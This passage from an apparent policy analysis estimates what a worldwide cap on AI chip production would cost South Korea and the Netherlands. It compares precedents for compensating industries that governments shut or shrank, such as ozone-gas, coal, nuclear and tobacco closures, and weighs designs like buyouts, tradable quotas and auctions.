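In 2021 and 2022, memory makers expanded to meet pandemic demand for computers and phones. Customers then stopped buying and used up their stocks. The contract price of a common DRAM chip fell by more than 60 percent between early 2022 and September 2023.

| South Korea | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | $684bn | $632bn |
| Chip exports | $129bn | $99bn |
| GDP growth | about 2.7% | about 1.5% |
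| SK Hynix operating result | +6.8 trillion won | −7.7 trillion won |
| Samsung's chip division | +23.8 trillion won | −14.9 trillion won |
| Unemployment | 2.9% | 2.7% |

South Korea's chip exports fell by 24 percent in 2023, yet its economy kept growing and unemployment fell. Chip factories employ few people for the money they make, and SK Hynix and Samsung cut production rather than making mass layoffs. Record car exports also helped keep factories elsewhere in the country busy.

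The government's finances suffered more than the job market. Tax revenue in 2023 was 56.4 trillion won (about $43 billion), or 14 percent, below budget. Corporate tax accounted for about 25 trillion won of the shortfall. A weak property market also reduced tax revenue, so chips were only part of the cause. The government drew on a fund meant to stabilize the currency and cut transfers to local governments to avoid borrowing much more.

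Companies pay much of their tax the year after they earn the profit, so corporate tax revenue fell by another 18 trillion won in 2024, even though chip exports had recovered and grew by 44 percent that year. Samsung Electronics paid no South Korean corporate tax for 2023, for the first time in about half a century.

The same percentage fall in chip exports would hurt more today. The $31 billion fall in 2023 was worth less than 2 percent of GDP. A 24 percent fall from November's level would cost about $180 billion a year, or nearly 8 percent of GDP.

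The chip companies themselves are in a much stronger position. They lost money in 2023 because prices fell below their costs. At its present margin, SK Hynix could lose almost four-fifths of its revenue before it made an operating loss, even without cutting costs. A cap would therefore leave South Korea with less profit to tax, invest and pay out, but its memory makers would be unlikely to fail.

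### Shares, pensions and taxes

At the end of 2025, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up about a third of the value of South Korea's main share index. If both lost half their value, the index would fall by about a sixth even if no other share moved. Their share of the index has probably grown since, because their profits have risen much faster than other companies' profits.

Foreign investors own about half of each company and would bear about half the loss. But about 14 million South Koreans, more than a quarter of the population, own shares, and around 5 million of them own shares in Samsung. Most South Korean household wealth is in property, though, so a fall in share prices would probably reduce spending less than a similar fall in the United States would.

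The National Pension Service, which manages the public pension fund, owns 7 to 8 percent of both Samsung and SK Hynix. At the end of 2025, it had roughly a sixth of its money in South Korean shares. If a third of that was in the two companies, halving their value would cost the fund about 3 percent of its assets. Current pensions wouldn't be at risk, but the fund would run out somewhat sooner.

Share prices and the economy can also move in different directions for a while. The index was already 30 percent below its mid-September level on November 25, but the Bank of Korea raised its 2027 growth forecast the next morning.

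Lost tax revenue is the larger problem. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about 83 trillion won in the third quarter. At the national corporate tax rate of 25 percent, a full year at that level would produce about 83 trillion won in tax before deductions for investment, equal to 11 percent of the government's 2026 budget. If a halving reduced South Korea's export income by $214 billion, as in the second row of the earlier table, the government could lose more than $50 billion in corporate tax.

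How much that would hurt depends on what the government does with the windfall in the meantime. If it saves the money or pays off debt, it can absorb the loss later, but if it commits the money to permanent programs, it will have to cut them or borrow. The Korea Times' *BOK expected to raise Korea's 2026 growth estimate to over 3%* (2026) reported that economists surveyed in August already expected higher tax revenue to pay for more public spending.

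Most households have gained little from the boom so far. The central bank's governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged in November that household spending had yet to benefit fully (Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). The bank expected the gains to spread from early 2027 through company investment, bonuses and public spending (Edaily (2026), in *한은 "반도체 호황 파급효과 내년 1분기부터 뚜렷해질 것"*). In 2025, SK Hynix agreed to share 10 percent of its operating profit with staff, which at the latest rate comes to about $25 billion a year in bonuses.

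A cap in 2027 could therefore come just as other South Koreans began to benefit. They would miss out on a gain they had expected, which may be politically harder to accept than the 2023 slump, when nobody had promised them a gain.

### ASML and the Dutch economy

The Netherlands depends on chips mainly through ASML. Economists at the Dutch bank ING estimate that the company will directly produce 1.6 percent of Dutch GDP in 2026, up from 1.3 percent in 2025 and 0.1 percent in 1995. Adding Dutch suppliers and related investment brings the total to 2.2 percent, according to IO+'s *ASML zet Nederland voorop in Europese techrace, zegt ING* (2026).

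ASML looks larger as a share of exports. Its worldwide sales were €32.7 billion in 2025, equal to 5 percent of the €655 billion of goods that the Netherlands exported. But more than half of those exports are re-exports, goods that pass through Dutch ports and warehouses on their way to other countries, and they add little to GDP. *Dutch earnings from exports*, a study by Prenen and Voncken for Statistics Netherlands (CBS), found that in 2023 each euro of re-exports earned the country 12 cents, compared with 51 cents for a euro of goods made there. On ING's estimate, ASML earned the country about 47 cents per euro of sales in 2025, nearly twice the share Taiwan keeps from an AI server.

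The Dutch chip sector employed 43,200 people in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2019 (CBS's *Semiconductor sector in the Netherlands was worth €46 billion in 2025*). That is less than half a percent of Dutch workers. ASML employs around 20,000 people in the country, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Most of the other jobs are at its suppliers and at companies such as NXP, which makes chips for cars and wouldn't be directly affected by a cap.

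Many of these jobs are around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven. IO+'s *Dutch industry grows thanks to AI and chips despite wars* puts the region's share of Dutch exports at more than 12 percent, counting ASML, NXP and hundreds of suppliers. A small supplier that makes one part for ASML's lithography machines has few other customers for it. ING also found that temporary employment agencies are among those benefiting most from the machinery industry's growth, so agency workers would probably lose their jobs first.

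Engineers who lost their jobs would have a good chance of finding others. *Sustaining High-Tech Leadership in a Fragmenting World*, a paper by IMF staff (Budina, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2026), found that a shortage of workers was one of the main limits on Dutch high-tech companies. Finding another use for a supplier's factory would be harder than finding new jobs for its staff.

ASML pays a modest share of Dutch taxes. Its worldwide income tax expense was about €1.7 billion in 2024. Even if all of it had gone to the Dutch government, it would have been only about 4 percent of Dutch corporate tax revenue. The Netherlands taxes profits from innovation at a reduced rate of 9 percent, which lowers ASML's bill.

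### Research and the Nokia comparison

ASML accounts for a much larger share of Dutch research than of Dutch GDP. *ASML vs Nokia* (2024), an analysis by the Dutch research institute TNO, reported that ASML's research spending rose from about €744 million around 2016 to €2.8 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure was about an eighth of all research spending in the country. If a freeze removed the market for ASML's next generation of machines and the company cut its research budget by a quarter, national research spending would fall by about 3 percent.

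TNO compares the Netherlands with Finland, whose economy once relied on the phone maker Nokia. Around 2000, Nokia produced nearly 4 percent of Finnish GDP. Its share fell to 0.5 percent by 2011, after smartphones from Apple and Samsung took its customers. The information technology sector's share of Finnish research spending fell from about 40 percent around 2010 to 20 percent in 2018. Nokia's decline hurt Finland for years, though it also pushed skilled people into startups and other industries.

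ING's economists don't expect the Netherlands to repeat Finland's experience, since ASML's total share of GDP is well below Nokia's peak and the Dutch economy is more varied. Nokia also lost its customers to better products, while under a cap ASML would still be the only maker of EUV machines and could sell them again if governments lifted the limit. A permanent cap would be more like what happened in Finland, because the customers ASML lost wouldn't come back.

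### A small loss that comes early

On the earlier estimates, ASML would lose 23 percent of its yearly sales under a freeze, 32 percent under a halving and 34 percent under a ban. If suppliers and related investment shrank in proportion, Dutch GDP would fall by about 0.5 percent under a freeze and 0.7 percent under a halving or a ban. In a year when chipmakers filled their idle AI lines with other work and ordered almost no advanced machines, the loss could exceed 1.1 percent of GDP. The Dutch economy grew by 1.6 percent in 2025, so the loss under a freeze would equal about a third of a year's growth.

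Of the three economies, only the Netherlands would clearly sell less under a freeze than it does today, and its sales would start to fall before the rule took effect.

During the financial crisis, ASML's sales fell further than TSMC's and took longer to recover. In the first quarter of 2009, ASML's sales were 80 percent lower than a year earlier, and TSMC's were 55 percent lower. Over the whole year, TSMC's revenue fell by only 11 percent, but ASML's fell by 46 percent because chipmakers could meet returning demand with machines they already had. ASML had announced in December 2008 that it would cut about 1,000 jobs, mostly temporary ones.

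The Dutch government responded by paying for about 2,000 researchers from hard-hit companies to work temporarily at universities and public institutes. That kept research teams together until orders returned, and ASML's sales nearly tripled in 2010. The same program would be less useful under a permanent cap, because many of the researchers would need new careers.

### What the Dutch state has spent on growth

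In early 2024, ASML's managers warned that the company might expand abroad. They complained about limits on foreign workers and students, crowded roads, scarce housing and a full electricity grid. The Dutch government responded that March with Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package for transport, housing, technical education and grid connections around Eindhoven.

ASML stayed in the Netherlands, and work on its new campus near Eindhoven had begun by September 2026, according to The Hague Insider's *How the Netherlands is investing heavily to secure ASML's future in Eindhoven* (2026). The government is helping with permits, energy, housing and infrastructure. The campus is meant to have room for about 20,000 employees.

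A freeze would leave much of that campus unneeded, but most of the public money would still have gone to something useful. The country has a housing shortage, and Budina and colleagues describe long waits for grid connections in the same region. Houses near Eindhoven would not lose their value if ASML sold fewer machines, as long as other employers kept hiring.

### Lost sales to China

The Netherlands already limits ASML's sales for security reasons. Under American pressure, it has kept ASML from selling any EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it added licensing rules for the better versions of an older type of machine. ASML expected the tighter rules to affect 10 to 15 percent of its China sales in 2024. Its machine sales there were about €6.4 billion in 2023, so the loss would have been somewhat less than €1 billion.

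Total sales to China rose instead, to about €10 billion in 2024, as Chinese companies rushed to buy the machines they could still get. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch 2025 exports to China and the US fell* (2026) reported that Dutch exports to China then declined in 2025 because of lower sales of specialized machinery, while exports to Taiwan rose. ASML still had record worldwide sales that year.

These limits have therefore cost the Dutch economy little so far, apart from lost EUV sales to China, which are hard to measure. A stricter American bill, the MATCH Act, could raise the cost. The limits are a poor guide to what a worldwide production cap would cost, because ASML, like Nvidia, could sell to other customers.

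The export rules may have prepared Dutch politicians for part of the debate over a cap. They have accepted that security can justify limits on ASML's sales, and they have seen the United States set the terms. If Washington and Beijing negotiated a cap, the Dutch would again face terms set by other governments, with more money at stake.

### Room to absorb the loss

All three governments could afford to borrow. At the end of 2025, public debt was about 25 percent of GDP in Taiwan, 50 percent in South Korea and 45 percent in the Netherlands, compared with more than 100 percent in the United States. High chip prices have since lowered South Korea's ratio by raising its GDP, but a fall in prices would push the ratio back up just as tax revenue dropped. The Netherlands must follow the European Union's debt rules, though its debt is well below their 60 percent limit.

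South Korea's other industries could offset more of a loss in chip sales than Taiwan's, which are too small to make up for a large loss in electronics. South Korea exports almost $60 billion a month of products other than chips, including cars, ships, steel and chemicals. Cheaper memory would help some of the makers of these products, as would a weaker won. The Netherlands has the most alternatives of the three, with large pharmaceutical, food and business-service industries that have little to do with AI chips.

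The table compares the losses with 2026 income, before any government support. Taiwan's figures assume constant chip prices, and South Korea's include the fall in the price of ordinary memory.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | None at first | None at first | 0.5% of GDP |
| Halving | 4.8% | 4.6–9.3% | 0.7%, briefly over 1.1% |
| Ban | 9.7% | 9.2–16% | 0.7%, briefly over 1.1% |
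| When the loss begins | When factories cut output | Within months, as memory contracts come up for renewal | When chipmakers expect a cap |
| Who loses jobs first | Server assemblers | Builders of new factories | Agency workers and small suppliers |
| Public debt, end of 2025 | About 25% of GDP | About 50% | About 45% |
| Other industries | Few large exporters | Cars, ships, steel and chemicals | Broad, mostly unrelated to chips |

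## What have governments paid when they shut or shrank an industry?

Governments that shut part of an industry for the public good often pay the owners, though usually less than the owners ask for. Most of the industries they have paid were small or already in decline, which kept the sums low.

### Ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for a worldwide chip cap because it limited production in many countries and included payments for closing factories. Rich countries finance its Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra costs of complying with the treaty.

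In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to stop making CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators. India's money compensated producers for keeping within annual production ceilings, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. India stopped production in August 2008, almost 17 months ahead of schedule according to Garima. China closed its CFC factories nearly three years early, according to the World Bank (2013).

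The Fund then promised China up to $385 million to end production of HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced CFCs, by 2030. The money also covered idle capacity, according to UN News (*UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*). China had to dismantle its production lines. The treaty allows plants to make HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, but plants that took the money couldn't switch to this, which would have let them keep making the same gas after being paid. IGSD's *China and Montreal Protocol Team Up for Fast Climate Protection* (2013) put the price at less than five cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided.

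A separate United Nations scheme paid some of the same factories far more. Making one common HCFC also creates HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and factories could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Michael Wara, a Stanford researcher, calculated in 2007 that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while capturing the gas would cost less than €100 million. The scheme paid factories what the credits were worth to buyers, rather than the cost of stopping production, which the Multilateral Fund covered.

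Production has mostly stayed down. HCFC use in developing countries is about 64 percent below its baseline, judging from figures in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). But from 2014 to 2024, production exceeded reported use by enough to supply those countries for 1.7 years at the 2025 limit. In 2018, atmospheric scientists also found that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had been rising again for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after a crackdown. The Fund had paid to close the known factories, but this didn't prevent people from building new ones, though a secret factory for advanced AI chips would be much harder to build.

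### Auctions for German hard coal

Germany decided in 2020 to end coal power by 2038. It held reverse auctions for hard coal plants, in which each owner bid the payment per megawatt of capacity it would accept to stop burning coal. The regulator ranked the bids by cost and emissions and accepted the best ones until it had enough capacity.

The first round of Germany's coal-closure auctions attracted more bids than the regulator needed. It cost €317 million, an average of €66,259 per megawatt against a legal maximum of €165,000, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure*. The first five rounds closed 10 gigawatts for about €700 million of federal money, according to a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen described in the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023).

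Owners had good reason to bid low. The legal maximum bid fell over time, and from 2027 the government could close plants without paying anything. If an auction attracted too few bids, the regulator closed the oldest plants without compensation. In the last round, owners offered only 280 of the 542 megawatts on auction, so the regulator banned coal burning at a plant of nearly 780 megawatts and paid nothing, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

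The Moorburg plant in Hamburg was among the first winners. It had opened only in 2015 and cost about €3 billion to build. Its owner would have received at most €240 million, even at the highest accepted bid, so a new plant can be cheap to close if it earns little.

Low bids can also mean that a government is paying for closures that would have happened anyway. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024) point out in *The economics of coal phaseouts* that winners of the first round had to stop operating within a month, which favored owners who were already planning to close. Germany also let closed plants reopen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and by January 2023 plants with 40 percent of the capacity it had paid to close had declared a temporary return.

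### Negotiated payments for lignite

The German government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG up to €1.75 billion from the federal budget for phasing out lignite, or brown coal. It negotiated the payments because the two companies owned 90 percent of the country's lignite capacity, which left too few bidders for a competitive auction.

Germany seems to have decided what to pay RWE before making the calculation used to justify it. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) describes Germany's original estimate of the profits RWE would lose. Some of the forecasts ran to 2061, assumed that plants could operate for up to 70 years and relied on 2018 projections of fuel and carbon prices. The European Commission doubted these assumptions. Germany then submitted a new calculation that counted only eight units, each for less than three years after its closure. Electricity prices had risen so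 much that these profits were worth €2.2 billion, more than the €1.7 billion present value of the payment.

RWE's compensation stayed at €2.6 billion even after the company agreed to close three of its largest units in 2030 instead of 2038. By their closing dates, 14 of its 16 units would have had no value left in its accounts, and the other two would have been worth about €570 million. Paying only for unrecovered investment would therefore have cost much less than paying for lost profits, although RWE also faced extra costs at its mines.

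Germany was more careful in its deal with LEAG. The company first receives money for fixed costs, such as support for workers who lose their jobs. A formula will determine its lost profits when each plant closes, and the total can't exceed €1.75 billion, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. If the plants are unprofitable by then, the government can pay less.

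### Germany's nuclear settlement

In 2010 Germany allowed its nuclear reactors to produce more electricity before closing. It reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and set fixed closing dates. The power companies sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but found that it partly violated the right to property (*The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2016).

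The court required payment for two losses, described in the settlement contract, the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021). The first was money companies invested between October 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension. The second was electricity that Vattenfall and RWE were allowed to generate but could no longer produce in their own reactors before the closing dates. Their competitor E.ON had enough reactors to use its whole allowance, so the law treated the companies unequally.

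The German government didn't fix the problem until 2021, when it agreed to pay four nuclear operators €2.43 billion. The Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU* shows that €2,285 million was for electricity the companies could no longer generate and only €142.5 million was for wasted investment. Vattenfall received €1,425 million, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

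The German government paid €33.22 for each megawatt-hour of lost nuclear production. E.ON bought some of Vattenfall's unused allowance for €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and the government paid the difference. Vattenfall had almost no other buyers, so the low price doesn't prove that the government overpaid. In return for the money, the companies dropped all their claims, including an arbitration case in which Vattenfall had sought €4.7 billion. Germany's last reactors closed in April 2023.

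### The tobacco buyout

The American tobacco buyout ended a production cap. Since the 1930s, farmers had needed a quota to sell most kinds of tobacco, and the limit kept prices high. Owners could sell or rent out their quotas, so people who no longer farmed owned many of them.

Congress abolished the federal tobacco quota system in 2004. It paid quota owners $7 and growers $3 for each pound of quota, a total of about $9.6 billion spread over ten years. Congress set these rates without an auction. Tobacco companies funded the payments through a levy based on their market shares.

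Although the buyout wasn't meant to reduce tobacco production, production fell by about a quarter in the first year. It then recovered much of the loss as larger farms expanded under free competition. The number of tobacco farms dropped from about 57,000 in 2002 to 16,000 in 2007. Production later declined again as people smoked less.

A chip cap could create the same problem. If governments gave TSMC or Nvidia free production permits, the permits would soon be valuable, and their owners would expect compensation if the cap ended. Permits that expired every year would be much cheaper to abolish.

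### The Dutch coal ban

The Netherlands passed a law in 2019 that gave its newest coal plants until 2030 to stop burning coal. The plants could switch to another fuel, such as biomass, but their owners would receive no compensation. RWE claimed €1.4 billion and Uniper €1 billion, according to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*.

In November 2022, a court in The Hague rejected both claims. It accepted that the law interfered with the companies' property but found this lawful and proportionate (IISD, *Dutch court denies compensation to RWE and Uniper*). It also said the companies could have foreseen a ban. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), the companies argued that the Dutch government had invited them to build the plants, while the government said the plants were already losing money. Both companies appealed.

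The Dutch government did pay when it gave less notice. Hemweg 8, an older plant in Amsterdam, had to stop at the end of 2019, and its owner, Vattenfall, received €52.5 million. In January 2022 the government also limited coal plants to 35 percent of their possible output. It lifted the limit in June because of the energy crisis, but RWE still received about €330 million for less than six months of lost production at one plant, when electricity prices were extremely high. Compensation for an AI chip cap could also be large, because the cap would restrict a product while it was scarce and very profitable.

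### When must a government pay?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If the government seizes a factory, it normally owes the owner the factory's market value. If it only restricts what the owner may do with the factory, courts usually apply a test from the 1978 case *Penn Central*, and owners rarely win. Courts weigh the owner's loss, the expectations on which the owner invested and the nature of the government's action.

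In *Horne* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for raisins it made farmers hand over. The court noted that a limit on production might cost a farmer just as much without being a physical taking. During the Second World War, the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more urgent work. The Supreme Court decided in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing, because it had never taken possession of the mines.

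European human rights law also distinguishes between taking property and controlling its use. According to GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022), the court first asks whether the claimant has property, whether the state has interfered with it and whether the interference has a basis in law. It then asks whether the state was pursuing a public interest and struck a fair balance between that interest and the owner's. A state must nearly always pay close to the value of property it takes, but may owe nothing if it only controls how the property is used. Hoped-for profits usually don't count as property.

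Investment treaties let foreign companies argue before an arbitration panel, instead of in a government's own courts, that a rule amounts to expropriation or treats them unfairly. They often lose if the rule protects the public and applies equally to domestic firms, as Philip Morris did in 2016 over Uruguay's restrictions on cigarette packaging. Treaty claims against the Dutch coal ban also failed. SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible* (2023) reports that RWE's case was inadmissible under EU law and that Uniper withdrew its claim at the request of the German government, which had taken over its parent company.

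### A fab that can't make AI chips

If the United States barred a fab from making AI chips but let it make phone and PC processors, the owner would probably receive no compensation. The government wouldn't have taken the factory, and the factory would still have a profitable use. On the earlier estimates, TSMC's operating profit would fall by 22 percent if AI chip production were halved and by 44 percent if it were banned. American courts have rejected compensation claims from owners whose property lost three-quarters of its value.

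A European court would probably reach the same result if the government gave enough notice, because a fab can switch products much as a coal plant can switch fuels. The owner would have a better case if the government had recently paid it to build AI capacity. TSMC and Samsung, for example, received large American grants for new factories. Under the reasoning of the German nuclear case, a government might then owe the company for its wasted investment, but not for all the profits it had hoped to earn.

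Equipment with no other use could also support a claim. TSMC's advanced packaging lines and SK Hynix's HBM stacking equipment would lose a far larger share of their value than the rest of the companies' factories. But a court might measure the loss against the whole factory rather than one production line, which would make it look smaller.

| Government action | US courts | European courts | Investment treaties |
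|---|---|---|---|
| Bans AI chips but allows others | Probably no payment | Probably no payment if notice is long | Probably no payment if all firms face the same rule |
| Does so soon after subsidizing an AI fab | Stronger claim, still uncertain | Perhaps payment for wasted investment | Stronger claim |
| Seizes or dismantles the fab | Probably market value | Probably close to market value | Probably market value |
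| Orders owners to switch off installed AI chips | Uncertain | Depends on notice and remaining uses | Uncertain |

Most of the affected fabs are in Taiwan and South Korea, where the owners would rely mainly on local law. South Korea's constitution requires just compensation when the state takes or restricts private property for a public need, although courts accept many ordinary restrictions without payment. Taiwan's constitutional court has required compensation when a rule imposes a "special sacrifice" on particular owners. TSMC could claim such a sacrifice more easily than most companies, because a cap on AI chips would affect hardly any other Taiwanese chipmaker.

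Treaties would help some companies more than others. A company generally can't use a treaty against its own government, so TSMC couldn't challenge a Taiwanese cap this way. Samsung could bring a claim over its Texas factory under the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States. But that agreement lets either government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, which is how Washington would probably justify a chip cap.

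### Why some closures cost more

Germany paid roughly four times as much per megawatt for lignite as for hard coal.

| Closure | Payment per megawatt | How the government set it |
|---|---|---|
| German hard coal, first five rounds | About €70,000 | Auction |
| Hemweg 8, Netherlands | About €80,000 | Negotiation, short notice |
| LEAG lignite | Up to €263,000 | Negotiation, with a formula for lost profits |
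| RWE lignite | About €295,000 | Negotiation |
| Newer Dutch coal plants | €0 | Law, ten years' notice |

Negotiation explains only part of the difference. Lignite plants had cheaper fuel and higher expected profits than hard-coal plants, and their owners also had to deal with the mines. But owners know their costs better than governments do, and Srivastav and Zaehringer argue that this lets owners demand too much in private talks. An auction reduces that advantage if owners have to compete.

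Few companies own the plants that make AI chips, and Srivastav and Zaehringer think auctions don't work in that situation, so a competitive auction for AI chip production would be hard to organize. The Canadian province of Alberta negotiated with three private coal companies and set aside a little over 1 billion Canadian dollars.

An older plant costs a government less to close only if compensation is based on unrecovered investment rather than lost profits. RWE's oldest units had almost no value in its accounts but could still earn large profits when electricity was expensive. The same could be true of a five-year-old TSMC chip factory, because the company will have written off most of the machines but may still be selling everything they make.

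The Dutch government gave owners long notice, and the first court to rule found that it owed them no compensation. The notice gave owners time to earn back some of their investment and prepare for other uses. Ten years' notice of a cap on AI chips could make the cap less effective, because TSMC could sell far more of them before the limit began and customers could stockpile them.

Governments risked paying for coal plants that were about to close anyway. Chip companies would be more likely to seek payment for factories they had only planned to build. RWE's case suggests how much the profit forecast matters, since the same €2.6 billion could be justified by decades of modest profits or a few years of very high ones.

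### How small the precedents are

The agreed payments to close ozone-gas factories, German coal plants and German nuclear reactors, plus the tobacco buyout, total about $19 billion. Nvidia now earns that much operating profit in just over three weeks.

The methods would also produce very different sums for AI chips. Germany could justify RWE's payment with less than three years of lost profits from each unit. Even if profits stayed at today's rate, three years of TSMC's lost profits under a ban would come to about $144 billion, and Nvidia would lose several times as much. Governments could afford to pay a declining coal industry generously, but paying chipmakers on the same terms would cost more than most governments could afford.

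A closed coal plant earns nothing, but halving chip production could raise prices enough to leave some chipmakers better off. If a government paid a chipmaker for its lost sales without subtracting the gain from higher prices, it might be compensating the company for a loss it didn't have.

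## What compensation could make a chip cap acceptable, and what would it cost?

Compensation for a cap could cost from $60 billion to several trillion dollars, depending mostly on whether governments pay for machines, lost profits or falls in share prices. Most published proposals mention payment in a sentence or two, and nobody seems to have estimated what it would cost.

Under Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip supply chain, governments would buy out the companies and buy back unregistered chips from whoever held them, perhaps at well above the market price. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but the inducements they describe are for countries. The treaty would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those offers failed.

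Other proposals deal with AI companies, data centers or consumer chips. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would put the two labs under public ownership and limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A would introduce tradable permits for consumer chips if their output seemed likely to roughly double. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs to pay for safety research.

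Nobody has turned these ideas into a detailed compensation scheme for a cap on AI chip production. Except where a source is named, the rules and amounts below come from applying ordinary economics to this case.

### Buying out the owners

A government could buy a whole company, a single factory or only the right to make AI chips. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, or about $261 billion a year at that rate. At 20 times yearly profit, buying the company would cost about $5.2 trillion. Buying all of TSMC would mean paying for a phone-chip business that the cap doesn't restrict, so it would make more sense to buy only its right to make AI chips.

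Taxpayers would fund a buyout, and employees and suppliers would get nothing unless the government paid them separately. Some of the money would go to Taiwan's government, whose National Development Fund owns 6.38 percent of TSMC, according to TrendForce. American taxpayers have also helped pay for some of the factories. TrendForce lists US awards of $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron, $4.75 billion for Samsung and up to $7.86 billion for Intel. A buyout at full market value would pay for part of those factories twice unless the government deducted the grants it had already paid.

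Owners and speculators could also profit from the timing of the announcements. News of a cap would push share prices down, and news of a generous buyout would push them up again. A government could reduce this problem by basing compensation on the average share price from before either became likely. Paying a high price for unregistered chips would create a similar problem by encouraging people to make or smuggle more of them, so governments would need to limit payment to chips made before a fixed date.

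### Paying factories to stand by

A cheaper option is to pay TSMC to keep its AI lines idle. On the earlier estimates, covering the fixed costs of the idle lines would cost about $16 billion a year under a ban and $8 billion under a halving. TSMC would still lose the profit on the chips it no longer made, so the payment would cover only about a third of its loss.

American farm programs have paid farmers to leave land idle since the 1930s. Farmers tended to idle their worst fields and work the others harder, so harvests fell by less than the planted area. TSMC could likewise offer its oldest lines if it were paid to idle production lines, or claim payment for lines it was about to convert anyway. Inspectors could reduce this problem by choosing the lines themselves and deducting from the payment whatever TSMC earned by using them for other chips.

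Governments could also pay TSMC to switch those lines to phone and PC chips. That would keep more people at work, but companies that already make such chips would face a subsidized competitor. Both versions keep the factories in good condition, so TSMC could resume AI chip production quickly if the cap ended. The drawback is that it could also do so if the treaty collapsed.

### Free quotas that companies can trade

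If governments give production quotas away, buyers compensate chip firms through higher chip prices. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes free permits for running AI models, not for making chips, but its two ways of dividing permits would also apply to chips.

Under the simpler method, called grandfathering, a company's allowance is

A = γ × H

where H is its past output (or, in their case, emissions) and γ is a number below 1. To halve chip production, governments would set γ at 0.5, so a company that used to make two million chips a year would get permits for one million.

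Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, which sets the number of permits a company receives by multiplying its current output by an efficiency standard and an adjustment for special cases. Their system uses benchmarking to reward companies that need less power for each calculation. Benchmarking would defeat a cap on chips, because a company that made more chips would receive more permits.

Free permits still discourage computing, because a company that uses a permit gives up what it could have sold it for. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, an operation costs a, a permit costs b, and k describes how quickly the benefit of extra computing declines. A company performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations without a permit system and (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)) with one. If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as an operation, the company halves its computing. The model takes the permit price as given, but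 in a real market the price would depend on how many permits the government issued.

One argument for giving AI companies free permits is that they might otherwise move abroad to avoid buying them. This argument is weaker under a worldwide chip cap, because TSMC couldn't escape the cap by moving.

Free quotas would compensate only the companies that receive them, which probably excludes ASML, the memory makers and the server assemblers. If governments based the quotas on output in the year before the cap, companies would also have a reason to raise production that year. An older baseline would prevent this, but Nvidia's sales have doubled in a year, so it would lose a lot if governments used 2024 figures. Bornstein and Bedi would also let companies save unused permits for later years, which could allow a sudden burst of chip production long after the cap began.

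### Auctions, taxes and an international fund

Governments could sell the permits and use the money to help the countries that lose most. If halving production doubled the price, an auction could in principle collect the resulting scarcity rent, up to $215 billion a year from Nvidia's customers alone. A training pause would reduce this income:

| Halving, with an elasticity of 1 | Most an auction could raise per year |
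|---|---|
| No training pause | $215bn |
| Pause removes a quarter of demand | $108bn |
| Pause removes half of demand | $0 |

On the earlier estimates, halving AI chip production would cost Taiwan $53 billion a year, South Korea $106 billion and the Netherlands roughly $10 billion, or $169 billion in total. An auction could cover this if AI companies still wanted nearly as many chips as before. But many supporters of a cap also want a training pause, which could eliminate the auction's income while most of the losses remained.

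Nvidia would lose the most under an auction. Its profit after tax would fall by about $136 billion a year, so governments couldn't use the auction to compensate both Nvidia and the three economies in full, even without a pause.

A tax on each chip could raise the same amount, but governments would have to guess which rate would halve demand. The United States already takes a share of some chip sales. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Economists, lawyers and security experts reacted with disbelief, according to Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). A 15 percent levy on all of Nvidia's data-center sales would raise about $65 billion a year if sales continued at their latest rate.

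Such a levy could weaken the cap, because a government that earns money from every chip has a reason to allow more. FDD (2025) warned that a later deal giving Washington a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China endangered the future of American export controls.

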